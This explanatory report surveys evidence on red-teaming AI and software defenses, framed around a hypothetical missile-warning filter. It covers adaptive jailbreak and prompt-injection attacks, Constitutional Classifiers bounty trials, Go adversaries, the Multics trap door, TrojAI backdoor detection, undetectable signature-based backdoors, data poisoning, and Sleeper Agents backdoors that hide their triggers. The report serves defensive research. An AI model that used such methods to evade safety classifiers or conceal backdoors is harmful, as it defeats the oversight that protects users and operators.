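In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading conference. Seven of them interfered with the gradient that the standard attack follows, for example by adding randomness, so the attack stopped without finding adversarial images that still existed. The inventors had taken this failure as a sign that such images were rare. The three researchers found the images by estimating the gradient in other ways, beating six of the seven defenses completely and the other in part.

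By 2020, many designers of defenses knew they should test them with adaptive attacks and reported doing so. Florian Tramèr and colleagues still beat 13 of these defenses, often by targeting a part that the designers' own attacks had neglected. The designers' mistakes were subtler than those of three years earlier, but the results were similar. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that even mathematically certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes a cycle in which each defense stops one kind of attack and then fails against another.

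This record may make defenses look somewhat worse than they are, because researchers who try to break a defense and fail have less to publish. Even so, a defender who relied on the inventors' results would have been wrong about most of these systems.

### Twelve language-model defenses

Chatbots brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide something its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, that makes the model act against its user's interests. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had attacked 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

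The inventors had generally either replayed a fixed list of prompts that had worked on older models or run a general-purpose automated attack with a small computing budget, which they did not adapt to their defense. Both methods can produce a very low failure rate. Two defenses that relied on extra instructions to the model let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The rate for a third, which trained the model on examples of past attacks, rose from 2% to 96%.

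Four of the defenses were filters, separate models that label each input or output as safe or unsafe. They resemble the false-track filter more than the other defenses do. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Adding more filters did not solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

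More than 500 people took part in an online attack competition. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A red team that used only the automated search would have found no successful attack in some cases where people found one.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defense could fail at all. Their results are therefore strong evidence against a claim that a defense has no usable flaw, but weak evidence about the resources an attack would need. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, as a capable opponent would. In their view, a good test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

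One approach has given image classifiers meaningful protection. Throughout training, developers generate new attacks against the current version of the model and train the model on them. But this protects only against the kinds of attack included in training, so the developer of a warning AI would have to guess what kinds of rocket burn or decoy a rival might use.

### Three defenses for a Go program

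Go should be a favorable case for a defender, because each player has a limited set of legal moves and the best programs play far better than any human. In 2023 Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained an adversary, a second program built solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could also query about positions it was considering. It won 97% of its games after training with about 10% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

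Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by creating ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Human players easily see the danger once someone explains it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developer had already begun adding positions based on the attack to the program's training. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary.
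- Tseng's team put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
- They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness.

The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives some of the results. A "visit" is one step in a program's search for a move, so a program with more visits searches longer. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

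| Target | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
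| KataGo after nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In each of the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat the new adversary in more than 95% of games when given enough search, and the final version also beat the earlier adversaries. A red team that tested it only against those opponents would have called it nearly secure. But another adversary, trained without access to any of the intermediate versions, found a different form of the same weakness.

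The defenses did help. That new adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, so extra thinking time protected well against it. Other adversaries still won often at much higher visit counts. The hardened program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it started from.

The 5% figure understates how much compute the new adversary needed relative to the defense, because it compares the adversary with all of KataGo's training, including learning Go. The nine rounds added roughly 6,600 days of work on one graphics processor, and the new adversary took about 1,400, or a fifth as much. The 467% figure for the vision transformer overstates the adversary's share, because that program had a short training run and most of its adversary's compute came from training someone had already done. The additional training used about 73% as much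 compute as the target's training.

A similar study of a Go program that combined both types of network found it more robust but still vulnerable. It is unclear whether anyone has since built a Go program that withstands a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might produce one, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them.

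Later work on other systems found the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a model that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining cut the success rate of a known attack from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a retrained attacker then found a new weak point. The model's accuracy on ordinary data also fell, from about 96% to 94.5%. A similar fall in a filter that handles 6,500 tracks a month would mean nearly 100 more mistakes a month. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and defending robots, partly through false sensor readings. The defenders fixed specific failures, the attackers adapted to the fixes, and some kinds of attack remained unsolved.

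An amateur Go player watching KataGo's games could have prevented most of the losses, but a missile-warning crew could not intervene on a track that the false-track filter had already removed.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The largest public tests of this kind of defense were run on Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and block. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

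In the first test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 of them were active over two months. The team estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

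No participant succeeded in getting all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and under a stricter standard nobody got more than six. One report that looked like a success depended on an error in the surrounding software, which let participants see a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged it. An attacker could exploit errors in that software as well as flaws in the classifier.

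The prototype also refused too many harmless questions, which was a serious drawback. A missile-warning filter involves a similar tradeoff. A filter that discarded almost nothing would be very hard to trick into discarding a real launch, but it would not reduce false alarms much.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of its model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Some 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The system held for five days, so a trial of that length would have missed the failures that followed. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and rated another as borderline.

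The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The public trial used different questions and gave participants an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Luck could also explain much of the difference. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at random, once every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test would end without one about 44% of the time.

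Both tests also counted a jailbreak as a success only if it worked on every question. The programmer Simon Willison objected that one that worked on only some of them would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's choice makes sense if a would-be weapon maker needs help with every step. It would make less sense for a warning AI, since a rival might need to hide only one type of missile.

Anthropic later redesigned the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems in further paid tests. An attack counted as a serious find if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

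| System | Attempts | Serious finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The newer systems seem stronger than the old one, though the last improvement rests on a single vulnerability and could be chance. The time attackers needed is less clear evidence of improvement. The one universal jailbreak against the second system took 100 hours, while the four against the previous generation took 27 hours on average. But the only serious vulnerability in the everyday version took 30 hours to find.

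In more than half a million attempts, participants in the paid program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long the UK institute's experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a red team that attacks the safeguards of leading AI models in cooperation with their developers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the earlier model to answer questions about biological misuse. The team needed more than seven hours to do the same with the later model, and had to invent a new attack. The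 first attack worked 98% of the time and the second worked 89% of the time.

That is a roughly 40-fold increase in effort, but the two models show the best case, since biological misuse is among the areas developers defend most heavily. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, put the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it resisted jailbreaks. The gains came from engineering work on the safeguards, so a defender cannot count on a more capable model to provide them.

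The figures for 2026 are harder to compare. In February the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what may be the same test, with a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

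Six hours for hacking is less than the seven for biology, but it would be a large improvement if hacking was one of the areas where 10 minutes used to be enough. It is unclear how long the team would need against the stronger models released since then.

### The case that hardening works

A developer could reasonably reply that this is progress, because known attacks stop working and new ones take more skill and time. KataGo's added positions stopped the original adversary. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training an attacking and a defending language model together reduced the success rate of one established attack from 45.0% to 7.2%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that an older family of attacks, which disguises the wording of a request, worked at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. OpenAI reports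 that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for an earlier model.

Fooling a classifier may also leave attackers with a worse result. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks that hid a request from the classifiers, and the chatbot's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A rocket burn that fools a classifier might similarly reduce a missile's range or accuracy, which would make the trick less attractive.

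A warning AI without such hardening would probably be much easier to fool, but the company's own figures deserve the same caution as the inventors' tests of earlier defenses. Protection can also weaken in an update. In the study of Claude models, a low-effort form of persuasion worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the next release, Fable 5.1, even though that release was better protected in another area. A military that retrained its filter every year would need to repeat the whole test each time.

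The evidence does not support a claim that a hardened model has no usable flaw. The UK team found a way through every system it tried, and new adversaries beat all three defended Go programs. The evidence could support a claim about probability, such as one serious flaw found per 200,000 attempts, but only for attackers like the ones Anthropic paid, and a state's specialists might do far better.

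Hardening is most useful as evidence for a bound on the effort an attack requires, but the published times are not minimums. A rise from 10 minutes to seven hours suggests the true minimum rose too, but a better attacker might still need only one hour. These amounts of work are also small for a state. At 1,800 working hours a year, the 3,700 hours that all participants in Anthropic's public trial spent would occupy two people for about a year.

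### Open queries and a classified model

The attackers in these cases had a great advantage over a rival that wants to fool a missile-warning model, because they could try something, see the result and try again, often hundreds of thousands of times. The UK team has had even more help from OpenAI, which says it provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off parts of the defense so the team could test the others separately.

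A rival would normally have to develop its attack on a stand-in model, and the attack might not work on the real one. The Go experiments give some idea of how much access matters. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 2.5% of its games against the vision-transformer program, which it had never encountered. After more training against that program, it won 78%, even though the program was searching 128 times as much.

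Keeping a defense's design secret seems to help less when the attacker can still query the system. One of the 12 defenses in the 2025 study depended on a hidden check. Attackers who knew nothing about the check succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95%. For a warning AI, keeping a rival from running inputs through the model may therefore matter more than hiding what type of model it is. If the rival stole a copy, the results from open systems would be a much better guide to what the rival could do.

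Anthropic also argues that in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and update the classifiers when someone finds a weakness. It did neither during the public trial. Such monitoring would be little use against a rival that practiced its attacks in private.

Secrecy also hurts the defender, because fewer people can test the defense. Constitutional Classifiers improved partly because hundreds of outsiders attacked them and some succeeded. Most AI red-teaming is much smaller. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that engagements ran from 30 minutes to two weeks. They also found in simulations that the wording of the instructions affected how often attacks succeeded. A program office that told its red team to look for altered rocket burns might therefore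 learn little about decoys. In the public trial of Constitutional Classifiers, which had 339 participants, only one entry produced a universal jailbreak. To run a trial of that size on a missile-warning model, the Space Force would have to find several hundred people with security clearances who were good at fooling classifiers.

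## Flaws planted before the test: Multics and TrojAI

The attackers who beat those classifiers and Go programs started with a finished system. A rival could act earlier and plant a flaw in software or a model before any red team sees it. Planted flaws can be harder to find than accidental ones, because whoever plants one can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. In the 1970s an Air Force team hid code in an operating system to see whether anyone would notice. Nearly fifty years later, a US intelligence research agency paid teams to look for backdoors in thousands of machine-learning models. Defenders found many of these flaws, but computer scientists have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test.

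### How the Air Force broke into Multics

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one large computer. Its designers had made security a main goal since 1965. The Air Force wanted to use it in the Pentagon for both Secret and Top Secret work, so the system had to keep some users out of others' files. Honeywell, which sold Multics, at first declined to improve its protection, saying it was already secure enough.

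To gather evidence that it was not, an Air Force team attacked the system between March 1972 and June 1973. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) concluded that Multics was safe enough for a group of cleared and trusted users but not for open use. They also thought its design was significantly better than that of other systems of the time, so the team had not picked an easy target. Karger and Schell (2002) reprinted the details with *Thirty Years Later*, their retrospective on the test.

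The team found weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. One privileged routine did not fully check the information that ordinary programs passed to it, and the team used this gap to read and change protected data. By overwriting the record that identified a user to the system, an attacker could pose as anyone, including the system administrator, while the list of people logged in still showed the attacker's own name. The team also got into the password file and could reset the dates that showed when a file was last changed. It debugged its attack programs on a duplicate system at another Air Force site before using them at MIT, much as Stuxnet's makers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges in Israel.

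A newer Multics computer had flaws too. In September 1973 the team demonstrated one to Honeywell by making an unauthorized message appear on an operator's console at the company's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell then knew that a flaw existed but took about six months to find the cause.

Karger and Schell had both worked on Multics at MIT, so one could object that they were insiders. They replied that they had left the project before anyone considered the test and had used no privileged accounts to break in. Any user at MIT could read the system's source code.

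### The trap door that Honeywell delivered

The team also planted trap doors, its term for hidden code that bypasses a system's protection. One, on the older computer, opened only with a password, so neither an accident nor ordinary testing would trigger it. The team put another into the development system for the newer computer. Honeywell copied its customers' software from that system and delivered the trap door to the Pentagon with the rest of the software.

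The 1974 report contained a brief hint about this trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, during an intensive security audit of the Multics site at General Motors. It was noticed because it returned an odd error. The team had made the code harmless, though changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous.

This is only one case, and the auditors did find the trap door in the end. But they had help from a mistake that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

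As a precaution, the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code, so that the Pentagon could compile its own copy without anything hidden only in the finished program. The 1974 report pointed out that an attacker could still alter the source code itself or the compiler, the program that turns source code into a working system. A corrupted compiler could add a trap door whenever it compiled Multics and copy its own corruption into each new version of the compiler. Ken Thompson later built such a compiler for the Unix operating system and described it in a 1984 paper.

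### Why breaking and patching could not settle the question

Karger and Schell argued that a "tiger team", an older name for a red team, "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". They also thought patching did not solve the problem, because the flaws came from basic design. Each patch removes a known flaw and leaves an unknown number of others.

In 2002 Karger and Schell were harsher about planted flaws, calling quality testing and authorized hacking "utterly useless" for detecting malicious software that responds only to a secret key. The arithmetic supports them if testers can only try inputs. A tester trying a billion keys a second would need about 290 years on average to find a random 64-bit key. Testers who read the code have a better chance, though a large system has a lot of code to read. Karger worked in an ethical hacking group at IBM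 by then, and both men accepted that authorized hacking finds some kinds of repairable flaws.

Their alternative was to concentrate security in a small core, which they called a reference monitor. It had to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every attempt by any program to reach any data.
- It is small enough for someone to prove it correct.

With such a core, a trap door elsewhere in the system could reach only the data the core let its program use, so nobody would have to find every flaw in the rest of the software.

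The idea had mixed success. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organization MITRE began to design a core for Multics, but in August 1976 an Air Force command ordered the service to end all its computer security work. An improved Multics without the new core earned the government's B2 security rating in 1985. Other developers later built small cores for other computers. One of these, GEMSOS, earned the higher A1 rating and was used on the open internet.

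By 2002 the large software companies had mostly ignored this work, and Karger and Schell thought security had worsened since the 1970s. They noted that one security module for Linux was nearly three times the size of the entire privileged core of Multics in 1973. Each had helped develop one of the later cores, so they were not neutral, but the government's ratings support their claim that the approach was practical.

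A core like this could stop an unauthorized program from changing a warning AI's model file or sensor data, but it could not check whether the model itself was sound. The false-track filter is allowed to discard tracks, so a filter with a backdoor could discard the track of a real launch without breaking any of the core's rules.

### The TrojAI contest

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program to find backdoors in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the program in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Reese managed the program and the competing teams wrote about their own methods in it, but independent testers ran the contest.

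The program assumed that a buyer receives a model from an outside developer and cannot see how the developer trained it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other test organizations produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round they published some models for practice, with labels showing which had backdoors, and kept others secret. Teams wrote software to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor, and NIST ran it on the secret models with no internet connection. Teams could submit new versions about twice a day, so the testers held back a further set of models to check whether teams were merely tuning their software to the secret ones.

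Most teams settled on one of two methods. In weight analysis, the software looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal numbers, usually by comparing the model with others known to be clean or backdoored. In trigger inversion, it searches for a small change that pushes many different inputs toward the same wrong output. For example, a small patch that makes the model label nearly every photograph a stop sign is probably a planted trigger.

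The table gives scores from some of the rounds. Each score is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Round | What the models did | Best score listed for trigger inversion | Score listed for weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 | None |
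| February 2021 | Classified images | 0.93 | None |
| May 2021 | Found names in text | 0.92 | None |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.86 | None |
| February 2023 | Located objects in images | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Moved through a simple game | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| November 2023 | Detected malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Identified hostile network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
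| April 2024 | Generated text | 1.00 | None |

These are good results for a problem that hardly anyone had studied a few years earlier. But the score of 0.91 depends on false alarms as well as on backdoors caught, so it does not mean the software catches 91% of backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In the contest, where half the models had backdoors, 90% of its alarms would be right. If only one in 1,000 models a military buys has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

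### Backdoors the detectors had not seen

The teams knew a lot about what they were looking for, because in each of the first four rounds they had at least 1,000 labeled practice models of the same general kind as the secret ones. Testers later ran the image detectors from each of three of these rounds on models from the other two, and most did worse outside their own round. One team's entries from December 2020 did well on that round's models, and several also did well on models from the round before, but none did well on models from the next round. The team's later entries worked on a wider range of models.

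Some detectors also had trouble finding backdoors that worked less reliably. In the April 2024 round, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams had perfect scores. Testers then ran those four teams' detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, a similar change lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Still, a rival might accept a less reliable trigger if it was more likely to survive inspection. But it would gain little from a trigger that hid only half the missiles in an attack, because the crew would see the rest.

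Clean models can also develop similar weaknesses on their own. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this. Such "natural" backdoors caused many false alarms in the contest. These alarms are less of a problem for a defender who only wants a safe model, since natural weaknesses are also worth repairing.

Reese and colleagues concluded that detection can reduce the risk, but that many detectors depended heavily on tuning for each round. They regard large language models as an unsolved problem. They recommend that organizations have a dedicated AI red team test models before critical use, and combine this with monitoring after deployment and checks on where data and models came from.

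The false-track filter may be easier to check for backdoors than a language model. Weight analysis worked best on small models, and a filter that uses dozens of features could be quite small. The Space Force could train clean filters and filters with backdoors of its own design, then build a detector by comparing them. The detector would be good at finding backdoors like those, but a rival's might not resemble them.

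### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

A better detector might catch what these missed, but detection can improve only so far. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest developer who trains a model for a client. They call a backdoor undetectable if no test that finishes in a practical amount of time can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one much better than guessing. There may still be a difference that a tester with unlimited computing power could find.

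Their most general proof concerns a tester who can run any inputs through the model and see the outputs, but cannot look inside. It relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with a matching public key can check the signature. The construction works roughly like this:

1. The developer trains an honest model and creates a secret key and a public key.
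2. The developer adds a step that treats fine details of each input, such as the last digits of its pixel values, as a possible signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the model gives its honest answer. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the developer wants.
4. To use the backdoor, the developer signs an input with the secret key, which changes the input only slightly.

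A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the honest one. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this in a practical amount of time, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption. If it holds, a red team that only feeds recordings into a model cannot find the backdoor, however many it tries. This kind of backdoor can be added to any model, but someone who could look inside the model might notice the added step.

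In a stronger proof, the tester sees the model's complete design, its internal numbers and its training data, and still cannot detect the backdoor. But this proof covers only certain models that learn from "random features". Such a model starts with a large set of randomly chosen calculations on the input, and training sets only how much weight each result gets. The developer uses the agreed training method and data, and cheats only when choosing the random numbers.

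The numbers look random but contain a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, making one secret change to an input reverses the sign of nearly every calculation, and therefore the model's answer. To see the pattern, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that the proof assumes is impractical to solve. Most modern neural networks adjust their calculations during training, so the stronger proof does not apply to them, but that does not mean they are safe.

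Against a warning AI, the signature method would probably be more useful to an intruder than to a missile designer. An intruder who could insert data into the system could set the last digits of each value exactly. A rival that could only shape a rocket's burn would struggle to reproduce a long signature, and a little noise would ruin it.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who cannot control the developer might still be able to add examples to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so an attacker may not need to control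 a fixed share of the data.

The main backdoor in that study was a simple one that only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The figure of 250 cannot be applied to infrared recordings, which are a different kind of data for a different kind of model. But the result is a reason to doubt that a large amount of clean data will cancel the effect of a small amount of poisoned data.

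Reviewing each example would catch some of the poisoned ones, especially in a collection of a few thousand recordings. But Reese and colleagues also describe attacks in which every poisoned example is correctly labeled and none looks suspicious.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot give a backdoor the kind of protection that a secret key provides. For the attack to work, the model must learn to recognize the trigger from a certain number of examples. A defender with as many examples, each marked to show whether it contains the trigger, can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. Making the trigger too complicated for the defender to learn this way would also make it too complicated for the model. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko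 found no backdoor that both worked and resisted this method.

But the defender needs those marked examples. Kaneko points out that they could come from red-teaming or from investigating an attack, and that an attacker can make them hard to get. If a rival saved its trigger for a war, American analysts would have no attack to investigate. The poisoned recordings might still be in the training archive, but nobody would have marked them. The proof also does not cover an attacker who changes the model's internal numbers directly or chooses its random numbers.

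### Remedies in a closed military supply chain

The Space Force can control its data and suppliers more easily than a company that trains its models on the public internet. Its recordings come from its own sensors, and people with security clearances handle them. A careful record of who collected, labeled and changed each recording would make tampering harder.

Even a closed supply chain has people and companies in it. The Multics trap door reached the Pentagon through its legitimate supplier, and Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can poison data or insert triggers. A contractor might also start from a public model or software library. Government tests may not make up for this, since the tests GAO reviewed left out counterfeit parts and at least one contractor's corporate networks.

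The military could also retrain the model from scratch, with data, code and random numbers that it controls. This would remove a backdoor a supplier had put in the finished model. It would also defeat the attack on random features, which works only if the developer chooses the random numbers. Retraining a small filter could be fairly cheap. It would not help if the poisoned data was in the military's own archive, because the new model would learn the same backdoor.

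Few buyers of a large commercial model could afford to train a new one from scratch. They could train the supplied model further on trusted data, but this is less reliable. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which backdoors survived standard safety training. In some cases, training the models to resist attacks taught them to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behavior instead of removing it.

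Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing what triggers it or whether it exists. A TrojAI team developed a method called Selective Amnesia, which first retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its ability to do its task and any backdoor. The method then retrains it to do its task using a small set of correctly labeled examples. The team reported that the method outperformed other leading defenses on image and text models.

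Large language models were much harder to clean. On a NIST leaderboard from late 2024, triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average after the top-ranked entry's cleaning. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but its models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to 25%, about the same as guessing. The top-ranked entry's models scored about 58%.

Reese and colleagues say that no current method can guarantee that a backdoor is completely removed, and that cleaning a model always makes it somewhat less accurate, even if it never had a backdoor. Goldwasser and other colleagues proved guarantees for some removal methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), but those guarantees depend on the task having a simple mathematical structure. It is unclear whether telling launches from fires has one.

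None of these remedies would stop a rival from poisoning the data through the sensors. A state that wanted missiles with a particular flicker to be classified as "other" could spend years burning heat sources with the same flicker on its own territory. American analysts would correctly label each recording "other", so the state would not need access to the training archive. The plan could easily fail, because analysts might become suspicious, the model might rely on other features, or the rocket might not reproduce the flicker well enough. But the Space Force cannot protect itself by leaving foreign heat sources out of the training data, because the filter has to learn to recognize them.

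## A permanent red team: the US Navy's submarine security program

A government could match a rival's years of preparation by running a red team for as long as the system is in service. The US Navy has come close to this with its SSBN Security Program, which since 1969 has studied how an adversary might find the Navy's ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs). The program is the best public example of a defender that has studied its own weaknesses for as long as its rivals have. But most of its findings are secret, and much of the public record comes from people who worked on it.

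### How the program began

An SSBN is useful as a deterrent because an enemy that cannot find it cannot destroy it in a surprise attack. The first American SSBN went on patrol in November 1960. Later that decade, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, tried to judge how safe the submarines were. Rozmus, in *SSBN Security*, an insider's history written after the Cold War, quotes its conclusion that in most areas there was "insufficient data and understanding" to estimate the threat reliably.

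In 1968 John S. Foster Jr., the Pentagon's research director, proposed a separate budget for submarine security. The Navy already employed experts in hunting submarines, but Foster worried that people who worked on both hunting and hiding would come to favor one over the other. He also expected competition between two groups to improve the work of both. Holmboe and Seymour say in *APL's Submarine Security Program* that the Navy set up the program in 1969, but they also give 1971 as its official start.

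The Navy office that developed the submarines' missiles managed the program and made the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a university research center, its technical lead. The Defense Science Board and the Secretary of Defense's office oversaw the work. APL's instructions were to leave "no stone unturned", to pay little regard to cost, and to be guided by the laws of physics instead of by what intelligence agencies had observed the Soviet Union doing. Physics might show what the Soviet Union could do in 20 years.

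The program was independent of the submarine hunters but less independent of the people who built the system. The office in charge was also responsible for the missiles, and APL had been part of the original team that developed them, so both had reason to hope that the submarines were safe.

### How the search works

Holmboe and Seymour describe a procedure that APL applied to each possible means of detection. It goes roughly like this:

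1. Analysts work out how an enemy might use the method, given the traces a submarine leaves, the way it operates and the state of the technology.
2. They list what they would need to know to tell whether the method could work. For sonar, one such question was how much a receiver could gain in an ocean that keeps changing.
3. Researchers try to answer these questions with theory, laboratory work and experiments at sea.
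4. The team assesses the threat, usually after a full-scale test with a real submarine.
5. If the threat looks feasible, the program develops new equipment or tactics against it. Otherwise, the team documents the result and moves on.
6. The team returns to old ideas as technology changes.

APL ran extensive sea trials to study the ocean as well as submarines, because detection depends on how strong a submarine's signal is compared with the background. In 1974 it flew instruments on a patrol aircraft to study magnetic fields in the ocean, and in 1976 it fitted a submarine with probes in the Sargasso Sea. For about a decade, supply ships carried its scientists on long voyages to measure temperature, salinity and currents.

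The program also made some deliberately pessimistic assumptions. According to Rozmus, its early analyses assumed that the Soviet Union would spend whatever it took and would succeed in an attack once it had located a submarine and had some means of attacking it. If a submarine looked safe under those assumptions, that was stronger evidence of its safety than a test against a typical opponent would have given.

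### What it found and what it missed

Rozmus reports that the program identified significant potential weaknesses in four areas: particular tones in the submarines' noise, the way crews raised periscopes and masts, contaminants in the wake, and certain brief sounds. In each case the Navy introduced equipment or tactics to reduce the danger. These results suggest that the program did more than reassure the Navy, although Rozmus helped to found it and still consulted for APL.

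Babcock (1986), in *Soviets Reportedly Step Up Research to Detect U.S. Subs*, quotes a Navy spokesman as saying there was "no realistic possibility" that the Soviet Union would deploy a system in the 1990s that significantly threatened SSBNs on patrol. This bound is more useful than a general assurance of safety because it specifies the attacker, the target and the period. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so events never fully tested it.

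The program also overlooked important dangers. Its early analyses covered only a surprise attack. When it examined a long conventional war in 1985 and 1986, it found potentially serious weaknesses in how the submarines operated, and the Navy changed its plans. A red team that visited once, for two weeks, would not have had the chance to correct such an omission 16 years later.

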